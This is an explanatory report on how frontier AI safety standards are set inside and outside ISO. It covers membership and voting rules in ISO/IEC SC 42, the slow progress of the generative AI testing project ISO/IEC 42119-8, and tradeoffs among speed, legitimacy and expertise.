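# Setting Frontier AI Safety Standards Outside ISO: Speed, Membership Rules and Legitimacy

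## What standards are and who sets them

Frontier AI safety standards are agreed documents on how to test, secure and manage the most capable general-purpose AI models, which could cause severe harm. AI laws tend to set only general duties, such as assessing and reducing risk, so someone has to specify what counts as a sound test or an adequate safeguard. In most industries, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a few similar bodies do that work. ISO admits one member per country, and its committees take years to write a standard, while AI companies release new frontier models several times a year. Governments, researchers and companies have therefore proposed or set up other bodies to write standards. These may be faster and more expert, but it is less clear why outsiders should accept their standards.

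### What counts as a standard

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its sister body for electrical technology, define a standard as a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, and that its drafters settled by consensus and a recognised body approved. The definition appears in their joint vocabulary, ISO/IEC Guide 2 (2004), which they reconfirmed in February 2026. A note to the definition, which the Croatian national standards body, HZN, prints alongside it, adds that standards should rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. For frontier AI, the note is harder to satisfy than the definition itself. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described consistent practices for evaluating AI as only beginning to emerge, so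 waiting for consolidated results may delay a standards committee for a long time.

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, contrast this narrow definition with a wider one from the political scientists Büthe and Mattli, which covers any rules that expert bodies set for quality or performance, with or without the force of law. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 AI standards experts, use the narrow definition because the wide one covers too many sorts of document to analyse together. But they also report that guidance, benchmarks and technical reports from companies and government institutes often work like formal standards in practice. Much of the detailed writing on frontier AI is of this kind, so the wider sense is more useful here. In this sense, a standard is a document of agreed rules or methods for repeated use, voluntary unless a law or contract makes it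 binding.

*Different types of standards*, an introduction from the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, sorts standards by purpose into five kinds. Terminology standards define terms so that other documents can rely on them. ISO/IEC 22989, for example, is a vocabulary for AI. A draft amendment to it adds terms for generative AI, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) makes that draft available to German users. Process and management standards describe how an organisation should run itself. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how a company assesses AI risks and documents its data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is certified under it (Anthropic, 2025).

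Measurement standards supply the metrics and reference points on which tests depend. One frontier AI example comes from NIST, whose report AI 800-3, announced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, aims to put the results of AI benchmarks on a sounder statistical footing. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare models.)

Product testing standards set out the test itself and sometimes the score a product must reach. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document for outside evaluators. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. Under the document, the evaluator first states the purpose of the test and defines the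 ability in question, then picks benchmarks that measure it and checks that the best models have not already reached the maximum score. The evaluator next sets the prompts and scoring rules, and runs experiments to draw out the model's full ability, since a badly prompted model can look weaker than it is. The document sets no pass mark. It also doesn't cover tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a dangerous task, which are among the tests that matter most for severe harm.

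Interface standards let products from different makers work together. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common way to connect AI applications to outside data and tools. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted it within about a year, and more than 10,000 public servers were running it.

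The five categories are only a convenience. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) uses four, and in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) merges measurement with product testing because the two overlap heavily for frontier AI.

### Why some standards spread by themselves

Anthropic's competitors adopted the Model Context Protocol voluntarily. A company that builds a connector wants it to work with every assistant, and a company that builds an assistant wants access to every connector, so each gains by using whatever the others use. Abbott and Snidal, in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, call this a coordination structure. The parties may disagree over which version to choose, but once they have settled on one, none of them gains by leaving it. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of railway gauges, where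 track of the wrong width makes the route useless.

Standards that limit harm to others have a different structure, which Abbott and Snidal describe as a prisoners' dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to hold back a model for a month to test whether it helps people build weapons. A developer that waits would lose sales and perhaps its lead, while most of the harm that the test might prevent would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. By skipping the test, a developer gains a month on a rival that tests and avoids falling a month behind one that doesn't. Both might prefer that both test, but neither can bring that about alone.

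This is somewhat overstated. A disaster would damage the developer's reputation and bring lawsuits, and leading companies have published safety frameworks and tested models without a standard requiring them to. But these motives are weaker than the incentive to make products compatible, and they vary from firm to firm. Participation in standards-setting seems to reflect this difference. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal standards process, with no tradition of taking part and little incentive to learn how.

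The distinction also makes ISO's failure to set internet standards weaker evidence that a newcomer could displace it in AI. ISO tried to write those standards but lost to newer organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Roberts and Ziosi point out that internet standards made networks work together, so users had every reason to adopt them. A newcomer in AI safety would have to find a reason for others to adopt its standards, as well as write them.

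### How a voluntary document gains force

Law can give developers a reason to follow a standard. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal obligations that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Developers can comply in other ways, but they then have to show the regulator that they meet the obligations. Under conditions set out in Article 41, the Commission can also adopt "common specifications", which carry the same presumption.

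California's frontier AI law, *SB 53*, is less demanding. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". An analysis in Lawfare puts the threshold for a large developer at annual revenue above $500 million. Because the duty is to describe an approach, a company could presumably meet it while relying on rather weak standards. The wording still helps bodies outside ISO, because it lists practices agreed among companies alongside formal international standards. The state may soon demand more. The Governor's announcement of 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presents next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

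A standard can also matter in court. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes another Californian law, SB 813, which creates a voluntary tier of government-credentialed auditors. If someone sues an audited company over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. The auditors' criteria would therefore affect the company's legal exposure, even though the law did not require the audit. Standards also influence regulation, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules encourage states to base technical regulations on international standards.

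Certification works without a statute. An accredited auditor checks an organisation against a standard and issues a certificate, which the organisation can show to customers. Anthropic and Google Cloud are both certified to ISO/IEC 42001. That certificate covers the company's management system and does not guarantee how a particular model behaves. Certifying the model itself is harder. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that language models change so often that a certificate might lose its value shortly after issue. Schiff of Purdue University analysed over 500 AI standards and finds more generally that it is hard to assess through audits and certifications whether organisations meaningfully follow the standards.

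The remaining route is through buyers, since a government can write a standard into its purchasing terms and a corporate client can demand that a supplier follow one. In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urges governments to use existing standards in procurement instead of setting their own requirements. Its members have an interest in facing one set of rules across many markets. But customers may have little power over frontier developers. In some industries a few dominant buyers impose certification on a whole supply chain, but companies in every sector use the same few AI models, and Roberts and Ziosi argue that this disperses buyers' power.

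### Who writes them

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, and its rules give different classes of member different rights. The IEC, which covers electrical and electronic technology, has a similar structure of national committees. The two run a joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which Fort regards as the most active and best-established body in the field.

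The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency. Organisations can join it directly rather than through a national body, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Introducing AI standards*. Fort notes complaints that the ITU's loose procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals. In Europe, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI correspond roughly to ISO, IEC and ITU. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards that support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

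The Standards Association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also writes AI standards. It works worldwide and by consensus, but governments have not formally authorised it. According to Fort, its participants are disproportionately based in the United States.

The established bodies, which are ISO, IEC, ITU and their recognised regional and national counterparts, have both this kind of recognition and formal procedures for reaching consensus. IEEE and the IETF have elaborate procedures but no official standing, so they count as outside bodies, though they resemble ISO far more than a company consortium does. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) acknowledges that documents from elsewhere may be "perfectly valid and relevant for their purpose" while lacking the disciplines of a formal international standard.

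Three kinds of outside bodies matter most for frontier AI. Companies form consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes technical reports on safety, and MLCommons, which publishes benchmarks. Governments run AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI and advise ministers. Some have other names, such as the American one, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A public authority may also convene experts to draft a single document, as the EU did for its code of practice on general-purpose AI.

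Eight companies each paid $350,000 for a say over strategy, budget and new projects in the foundation that now houses the Model Context Protocol, The Stack reported. An ISO committee, by contrast, gives each participating country one vote. Industry groups do have ties to formal standards bodies and government. MLCommons has a liaison with the ISO and IEC committees on AI, which lets it contribute without voting, and the American government backs industry's work on interfaces through a programme that NIST launched in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

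### Responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise

Fort proposes three tests for any body that would write frontier AI standards and uses them to score three ways of involving AI safety institutes. Responsiveness is how quickly a body can issue a standard and revise it when the technology changes. Legitimacy is whether those affected by the standard accept the body's right to set it, which depends on who took part, how they decided and which countries endorse the outcome. Expertise is the technical knowledge to write requirements that developers can carry out and assessors can check. All three tests apply equally well to a consortium, an institute or ISO.

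The clearest conflict is between speed and participation. ISO/IEC's procedural rules call for standards that are timely and widely recognised. They also require consensus, which means that a committee has to resolve substantial objections, and each additional participant may raise more of them. Several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because many newcomers could not attend regularly and reopened questions that the group had almost settled. One estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

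Expertise also conflicts with legitimacy because much of the knowledge about frontier models sits inside the few companies that build them, which a safety standard would constrain. These companies may draft the standard to suit themselves, but without them it may require things that nobody can measure. Safety institutes partly solve this problem because they employ technical staff and answer to governments, though outsiders may still object that only some governments have one.

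Open membership does not guarantee legitimacy either. Interviewees described an unequal contest inside ISO and IEC between well-paid specialists from large technology companies, who work on standards full time, and civil society experts, who struggle to find five hours a week. Some said these companies place experts in several national committees at once, which weakens the protection that one vote per country should give. Members from poorer countries often abstained. If an outside body falls short on legitimacy, the established bodies may therefore fall short too, though by less.

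How much legitimacy a standard needs depends on its content. A method for calculating the margin of error on a test score raises few political questions, and a small group of statisticians could settle it to most people's satisfaction. A threshold for how dangerous a model may be before its developer must withhold it is a judgement about acceptable risk, which expertise can inform but not settle. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees gave a parallel from discrimination law: a standard built on an American rule of thumb for fair selection rates would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. Countries may differ as sharply over how much risk from frontier AI they will tolerate, and they have little reason to defer to a threshold set by a body in which they had no voice.

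## Who may join and vote at ISO

ISO gives votes only to countries. Under its Statutes (ISO, 2026), each country has a single place, reserved for the standards body "most broadly representative of standardization" there. Since 1 October 2012, ISO has accepted new members only from countries that the United Nations recognises. Each full member has one vote, so Luxembourg has as many votes as the United States. The standards that members approve are recommendations, which any member may ignore.

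ISO has 173 members in three categories. Full members can vote and take part in all the work. Correspondent members can observe committees and adopt the resulting standards at home, but cannot vote. Subscriber members, typically from smaller economies, can only follow ISO's work. Companies and individuals cannot join. In a pilot in 2014 and 2015, ISO let correspondent and subscriber members vote in up to five committees each. The Statutes still allow ISO's Council to extend these members' rights in exceptional cases.

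The membership manual from the time of that pilot lets a member delegate its rights and duties to other organisations in its country, though the member stays responsible for them to the rest of ISO. Many members are government bodies, such as China's SAC, or have a government mandate. Others are private, such as the American member, ANSI, which is a non-profit organisation.

National positions usually take shape in a mirror committee, a domestic group that follows one international committee and prepares the country's comments and votes. The ISO/IEC (2026) Directives, the rulebook for technical work, make each national body responsible for taking account of all relevant interests in its country. They largely leave it to each body to judge how well it does this, since they provide only a self-assessment checklist. The current Directives took effect on 5 October 2026 and, according to a letter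 from ISO (2026) to its members, replace the separate supplement for joint ISO and IEC committees, so SC 42 now works under the same rules as every other committee.

### Members, experts and liaisons in SC 42

Any national body may join SC 42 as either a P-member or an O-member. P-members must vote and contribute to meetings, though abstaining satisfies the duty to vote. O-members receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. If a country has separate ISO and IEC bodies and both want to take part, they send one delegation and cast one vote. A P-member that misses a required ballot, or that skips two meetings in a row and appoints no experts, gets a reminder and can be demoted to O-member. ISO listed 31 P-members and 16 O-members for SC 42 in December 2020.

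Working groups draft the standards. P-members appoint experts to these groups, and the experts act in a personal capacity, not as national delegates. The convenor, who runs the group, can invite an outside specialist to at most two meetings. To attend more, the specialist needs a nomination from a national body or a liaison.

Liaisons, which have no vote, fall into three categories. Category A is for organisations that contribute to a committee's work as a whole, category B is for intergovernmental organisations that only want to stay informed, and category C is for organisations that join a single working group. Every applicant must be non-profit and have its own process for consulting stakeholders and reaching consensus. Applicants in categories A and B must also be legal entities with members worldwide or across a broad region. ISO consults the national body of the country where the applicant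 has its headquarters, and two-thirds of the P-members voting must then approve the application.

| Participant | Puts people in working groups | Can propose a project | Votes on opening a project | Votes on enquiry and final drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| O-member | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Category A liaison | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Category B liaison | No | No | No | No |
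| Category C liaison | In one group | No | No | No |

ISO's page for SC 42 lists 26 category A liaisons, up from the 19 that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) counted in November 2024. They include the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI. The three category C liaisons are the European Parliament, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification firms. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor any AI safety institute is listed under its own name.

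ANSI provides SC 42's secretariat, and Wael Diab, an American, chairs the committee until the end of 2027. The chair must set aside any national position and has no vote, but judges whether the committee has reached consensus, which gives the post some influence. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2026), the chair, committee manager, convenors and editors carry out the work programme after each plenary meeting.

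### Opening a project

A new standard starts with a proposal, which can come from a national body, a category A liaison, another committee, SC 42's own secretariat, or the central management of ISO or IEC. The proposer justifies the project, nominates a leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. P-members then vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks, though the chair can shorten this to eight.

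Two-thirds of the P-members that vote must support the project. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of the supporters must commit experts to the work. A vote against counts only if it comes with a reason, but the secretariat may not judge whether the reason is good.

For frontier AI, finding five countries that can supply experts may be harder than winning the vote, because few countries host a frontier developer or a well-staffed safety institute. If the committee can document that only a very small number of members have the necessary knowledge, it may ask the technical management board, which supervises all committees, to accept fewer than five. All the national bodies would still vote on a standard that began this way, but the standard would be harder to present as the joint work of many countries.

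Proposers also have an advantage despite equal voting. Everyone else reacts to their outline, and the committee considers their nomination when it appoints the project leader.

### How a draft passes

Once a working group agrees on a text, the committee's members have at least eight weeks to comment on it. The chair then decides whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee leadership must try in good faith to resolve such opposition, but a single determined opponent cannot block the text. If it is unclear whether there is consensus, the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting is enough for the text to advance.

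The text then becomes an enquiry draft, and all national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on it, including those that never joined SC 42. If it passes and needs no technical changes, ISO and IEC publish it. If it does need changes, the committee can put a final draft to a six-week vote under the same formula. A draft passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- P-members' votes in favour ÷ all votes cast by P-members ≥ 2/3
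- all votes against ÷ all votes cast ≤ 1/4

Abstentions drop out of both calculations, and so do votes against that come without technical comments.

Suppose 36 P-members split 25 to 11 and four other members vote in favour. The draft meets the two-thirds condition because 69% of the P-members support it, but it fails because 11 of the 40 votes, or 27.5%, are against, which is over the 25% limit. If one opponent switched sides, the share against would fall to exactly 25% and the draft would pass, but if that opponent abstained, the draft would still fail because 10 of 39 votes, or 25.6%, would be against.

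When only P-members vote, the limit on opposition is the stricter condition. A draft then needs 75% support, so ten of 36 countries can block it. Favourable votes from outside the committee reduce the share against. In the example, four more of them would lower it to 11 in 44, and the draft would pass even if all 11 objections remained. But once 13 of the 36 P-members object, outside votes make no difference, because support among P-members is down to 64%, which is too low for approval.

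After a rejection, the committee can revise the text and hold another vote, return it for further comments, turn it into a Technical Specification (a lesser kind of document), or cancel the project.

### Three routes for one clause

Suppose SC 42 is writing a standard on testing models for dangerous abilities, and the working draft lets evaluators report a model's score from its first attempt. An AI safety institute, an American AI company and a small civil society group all want a clause requiring evaluators to try hard to draw out the model's full ability before reporting a score.

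The British AI Security Institute would go through the British Standards Institution (BSI). One of the Institute's staff could join the British mirror committee and, if BSI nominated them, the working group, where they could propose the wording directly. If the working group rejected it, BSI could submit the clause as a British comment on the committee draft, and the committee would have to respond. BSI could also vote against the enquiry draft and give the missing clause as its technical reason, but it could not vote in favour on condition that the clause was added. It would be too late to add the clause at the final draft, when the rules allow no further technical changes.

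Institutes in other countries could do the same through their own standards bodies. The network of such institutes covers nine countries, and a new project needs five to commit experts. Each institute would first have to persuade its national standards body, which it does not control and, in some countries, may have little contact with.

The American company would start with ANSI, which could nominate one of the company's engineers to the working group. The company cannot become a liaison itself, because liaisons must be non-profit, but an association it belongs to may already be one. MLCommons, for example, can appoint experts and propose projects. An engineer appointed by either route would join the same group and have the same right to propose text. A company with offices abroad can also approach other national bodies.

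The civil society group could ask for a seat on its country's mirror committee, where it would probably be outnumbered. To become a liaison, it would have to be multinational in its aims and its standards work. If it qualified for category C, its representative could help to draft the clause but could not lead the project, and could attend the plenary only by invitation and as an observer. Working through Consumers International, whose comments must receive the same treatment as those of a national body, might be simpler. But if Consumers International refused to endorse the draft, the committee would not have to treat the refusal as sustained opposition. Consumers International would also have no vote, so it would need at least one country to argue its case.

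### Who has no direct voice

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it is not a member of the UN, so its standards body cannot join ISO. Taiwanese engineers could presumably still take part as experts if a liaison or another country's standards body appointed them, but they would have no national body to comment or vote on their behalf.

The EU has no vote either, although it has written the most detailed law on general-purpose AI. The European Commission and the European Parliament can contribute to SC 42 only as liaisons. This limits the EU less in practice because its member countries vote separately. For the May 2026 plenary of SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 P-members, ten of them EU countries. If only those 25 voted on a draft, the ten could block it by voting together. ISO's rules do not require this, and their standards bodies may disagree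 with one another or with the Commission.

Companies have no vote, but they supply many of the experts. India's national standards body, BIS, lists the people it has put forward for SC 42's working group on data. They include employees of Grant Thornton, an international accounting network, and of the Indian arm of Northern Trust, an American bank. Both had contributed to a standard on managing big data. A company can therefore take part through a country other than the one where it is based. There is nothing irregular about these nominations, since the employees work in India and may know the subject well.

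A multinational can participate through staff in several countries at once, as some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported of large technology companies. A committee may cap the number of experts that each P-member or liaison appoints, but this doesn't limit the total number who work for one employer. A company can also have staff on several mirror committees, where countries decide how to vote.

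A company can affect the result without winning over each of those countries. National bodies that lack a consensus at home are encouraged to abstain, and one abstention can be enough to defeat a draft. Suppose 27 P-members support a draft, nine oppose it and nobody else votes. Exactly 25% of the votes are against, so the draft passes. If a company's employees create enough disagreement in one of the supporting countries that it abstains, nine of 35 votes are against, or 25.7%, and the draft fails. The rules permit this, but the Indian list is not evidence that any company has tried it. A company would also have to overcome the other interests on each mirror committee, which should be harder where consumer groups, universities and government departments take part.

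### The case for equal votes

Defenders of these rules can point out that paying higher fees doesn't give a member more votes. Under the scheme in the membership manual, a full member's fee rises with its country's national income and trade, so large economies pay far more than small ones for the same single vote. Any UN-recognised country can also put forward its most representative standards body without an invitation from existing members. A company that dominated its home country's mirror committee would still control only one vote, and so would a government that ran its standards body directly.

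ISO's voting rules make it harder to push a bad standard through than to block a good one. If the only votes come from 36 P-members, a draft needs 27 of them to pass, which is more than any company or state is likely to control, but ten can stop it. Blocking seems the more likely danger for a safety standard that would cost developers money, and a coalition of countries that host AI companies or hope to attract them could do it fairly easily.

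ISO's membership is also broader than participation in its AI work. According to the manual, around 97% of the world's population lived in member countries. Yet the 25 P-members listed for the parent committee's plenary in São Paulo included only two African countries, Nigeria and South Africa, and one Latin American country, Brazil. Other full members can vote on a finished draft, but they have little say over its contents unless their experts help write it. They still have a right to take part, which no company consortium offers, and they can use it whenever they find people to send. A country that chose not to join has weaker grounds to complain about the result than one that was unable to.

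### The dispute over Chinese influence

Some Western officials worry that China uses standards committees as a tool of industrial policy, and that its experts and proposals follow a state plan. Chinese officials claim a large role in international AI standards. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that China's market regulator has led work on 29 foundational standards and coordinated 49 more for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) describes China's shift from active participant to leader. It also quotes the deputy head of a state standards institute, who says that EU bodies have adopted a Chinese-led standard on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259-4, as a reference for assessing compliance.

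These figures come from officials with an interest in a high count and appear to include unfinished projects and work outside SC 42. Even so, they suggest rapid growth. When ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reappointed the editors of 11 projects in October 2020, only one project had a Chinese editor, while four had British ones.

Leading a project falls well short of controlling the committee. In November 2024 the convenors of SC 42's five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. The group with the American convenor produced the data quality standard that Chinese officials cite, and the committee's chair and manager were also American. The formal decisions don't show open blocs either. The resolutions in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) passed unanimously unless otherwise noted, but this is weaker evidence than it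 looks, because members may settle their disagreements before a resolution reaches the plenary.

China's influence seems to come mainly from supplying proposals, drafts and experts, which the rules reward no matter who provides them. The regulator says China and several other countries have also drafted a guideline on the risks of generative AI, which it calls the first international standards proposal of its kind. If the guideline goes to SC 42 as a proposal for a new standard, China will have one vote on whether to open the project and will normally need at least four other countries to commit experts.

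## How long ISO takes: a generative AI testing standard and the Office Open XML vote

Once SC 42 opens a project, it has up to 36 months to bring it to a final vote. Until October 2026 the committee could choose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months, but ISO has since replaced the tracks with this single limit for every project. A project that has not reached the approval stage by then is cancelled automatically, although an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. The new limit is slightly looser for slow projects because it runs only to the start of the final vote, whereas SC 42's plans under the old 36-month track counted the time to publication.

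### From preliminary item to publication

If a subject is too immature for target dates, a committee can register it as a preliminary item, which lapses unless it becomes a formal proposal within 24 months. ISO/IEC do not count this period toward the 36 months. If a committee used all the time allowed, including the extension, an idea would take more than six years to become a published standard.

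Voting takes up only part of this time. The three votes and the committee consultation take 38 weeks at their default lengths. They can take as little as 20 weeks if the chair shortens the first ballot and skips the committee draft, and the enquiry draft needs no technical changes. Handling the text between votes can take longer than the votes. The secretariat has up to 16 weeks to submit an agreed draft for enquiry and up to 16 weeks after the enquiry vote to prepare the final text, which ISO or IEC then has 12 weeks to send out. Drafting the standard and answering comments take up the rest of the time.

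A published standard can also be slow to change. Under the old rules, committees reviewed each standard at least every five years. From May 2027 they will instead set a "stability date", the end of the period in which users can expect the text to stay the same. For a first edition, that date can be at most five years away, but each time the committee confirms the document, it can set a new date up to 12 years ahead. A committee can start a revision earlier, but a revision is a new project with its own drafting and votes. The quicker procedure for corrections covers only errors, not outdated content.

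ISO can update a document more often if a committee asks for a maintenance agency, a designated group that looks after a document that needs frequent changes. The technical management board appoints the agency, approves its rules and must authorise any power to change the text. This might suit a list of recommended benchmarks, which can become too easy for new models within months. It would be harder to justify for a danger threshold, because countries would have to let a small group revise a political judgement.

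### The progress of ISO/IEC 42119-8

The SC 42 project closest to frontier AI testing is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking generative AI and red teaming it, or attacking it with prompts to find its weaknesses. Singapore proposed the project, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing*. The editor is James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks.

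The proposal text in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* describes current testing methods as fragmented and reports that model developers are among those asking for standard ones. The standard would set requirements and give guidance on choosing tests, interpreting the results and documenting them. The proposal leaves out numerical details such as a minimum number of prompts. It covers only text-to-text systems and excludes attacks such as poisoning a model's training data.

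The dates so far are as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI safety institutes run a joint testing exercise that the proposal cites, so its text is no older than this |
| 12 September 2025 | The project begins in a joint working group of SC 42 and SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee |
| 20–24 April 2026 | Singapore presents the project at SC 42's plenary, which it co-hosts |
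| June 2026 | The project is still at stage 20.00, "new project registered" |

The start date comes from *Artificial intelligence*, the project's entry at DIN, the German standards body. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) still described the standard as "proposed" in April, seven months after work began. ISO notes that a working group has prepared a draft, so the project is further along than its stage code suggests.

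ISO's entry gives no publication date. If the 36 months run from September 2025, the draft must reach its final ballot by September 2028 and could be published as late as early 2029. The group could finish much sooner, but it cannot use the 12-month extension because 42119-8 is a Technical Specification, not a full International Standard.

Frontier models have changed considerably in the meantime. When the project began, OpenAI's GPT-5 was five weeks old. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a May 2026 podcast, Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), Gealy discussed how Anthropic's Mythos could amplify cyber threats. Anthropic had previewed that model in April. It announced Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November.

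This matters less for 42119-8 than it would for a standard that named particular benchmarks or scores. A requirement to explain why a test suits its purpose can outlast many models, but it leaves evaluators to decide how much testing is enough. The narrow scope may be a bigger problem. Developers now sell models as agents that use tools and act over long periods, and a standard for text prompts and text answers would cover only part of what those systems do. Most of the risks listed in the proposal, such as hallucination, toxicity, bias and leaks of sensitive data, are also not the severe harms that frontier safety standards are for.

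Gealy also leads an SC 42 preliminary item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, which comes closer to those harms. It was new in May 2026 and has no target dates. SC 42 had known about the gap since at least October 2024, when *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) listed "Safety (in general)" among the subjects that its working group on trustworthy AI had yet to address. ISO has set April 2027 as the transition deadline for existing preliminary items under the new 24-month rule. If the safety item became a project that month and used its full 36 months, it would reach a final vote in spring 2030. It may also never become a project, since not all preliminary items do.

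### Projects that moved to the slow track

SC 42's records suggest that its shorter tracks were often unrealistic. *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) shows that the committee moved four projects to 36-month tracks at one meeting. Filip's report, written six months later, covers only one working group but gives reasons.

| Project | Change | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
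| Generative AI terms (amendments to 22989 and 23053) | Both to 36 months | None given |
| Verification and validation of AI (17847) | To 36 months | None given |
| Visualising data quality (5259-6) | To 36 months | None given |
| Treating unwanted bias (12791) | To 36 months | Room for a second ballot, alongside the European committee |
| Robustness of neural networks, part 3 (24029-3) | To 36 months | Slow drafting; two meetings cancelled for lack of contributions |
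| Quality model for AI, second edition (25059) | 24 to 36 months, proposed | "Complex situation" |
| AI-enhanced nudging (25029) | 18 to 36 months, proposed | Difficult ballot comments and a manual transfer from the European system |

Some of these delays affect 42119-8 directly. Its proposal relies on the two amendments for its generative AI vocabulary, and SC 42's revised target for publishing them was 26 October 2026. 42119-8 also builds on ISO/IEC 23282, a standard for evaluating language systems that SC 42 moved to a 24-month track, and on 42119-7, a general red-teaming specification. 42119-7 was registered only in April 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a Serbian catalogue entry. Building on other documents prevents contradictions between standards, but a delay in one can then hold up the next.

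Even a technical report, which contains no requirements and so should be one of the easier documents to agree on, can take nearly three years. SC 42 approved work on a technical report about benchmarking AI quality, 42106, in May 2023 and planned to publish it in February 2025. It entered the publication stage only in February 2026, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC TR 42106*.

The workload is also growing. In the year to September 2024, SC 42 published 12 documents and opened 23 new projects, leaving 44 under way, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). The growth partly reflects demand, but each project needs editors and reviewers.

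### What causes the delays

Ballots are the easiest cause of delay to measure and the easiest for an outside body to avoid. ISO's default votes and consultations take about nine months, and SC 42 sometimes adds further votes. For example, before it opened a formal ballot on a project about managing generative AI risks, its members voted on whether to hold that ballot, agreeing by 23 to 6 with 11 abstentions. A company consortium or a government institute could publish as soon as its leadership was satisfied, but its standard would lack the recorded consent of countries, which is much of what makes an ISO standard acceptable abroad.

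Consensus also takes time in less visible ways, such as repeat ballots and redrafting. The bias specification went through two ballots, and only one country opposed it in the second. The second ballot may have won over the others, in which case it was not wasted. A specification on explaining AI decisions got a nine-month extension because working the changes into the text proved complicated, even though its drafters had settled the comments with strong agreement. An outside body with ten members would have fewer comments to settle, but if it consulted the public seriously, it would face much of the same work.

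Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that committees also lose time by returning to old arguments. The 2020 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives warned national bodies about this and told them to make their positions clear early. It also discouraged them from raising substantial comments for the first time at a meeting, since other delegations would have no chance to consult at home. Such delays should be less common in a body with a small, fixed membership and paid staff, and might be more common in one that let anyone join at any time.

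Expert labour is scarce both inside and outside ISO. The robustness project lost two meetings because nobody had contributed enough to discuss. Gealy edits 42119-8, leads the preliminary item on safety and co-leads the European standard on AI risk management, which suggests that few people do this work. An outside body that paid its drafters could get more hours from them, but it would still recruit from the same small group and might slow ISO down as a result.

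The last cause of delay is that the science is unsettled, which would be true whichever organisation wrote the standard. According to SC 42's 2024 business plan, understanding a technology's uses, proving the business case and writing the standards now happen at the same time. The international network of government AI institutes published its evaluation document ahead of 42119-8, but without a pass mark. The two cases suggest that procedure largely determines when a testing document appears, while the state of the science limits what it can require.

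### The faster routes

ISO offers several quicker procedures. They save time mainly by asking fewer countries to approve the text or by starting from a text someone else has written.

| Route | Who approves | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Specification | Two-thirds of P-members voting, over eight weeks | No maximum |
| Publicly Available Specification | A simple majority of P-members voting, over eight weeks | Six years |
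| International Workshop Agreement | The participants in an open workshop | Six years |
| Adoption of an outside document | Two-thirds of P-members voting, over four weeks, then all national bodies over 12 weeks | As for any standard |

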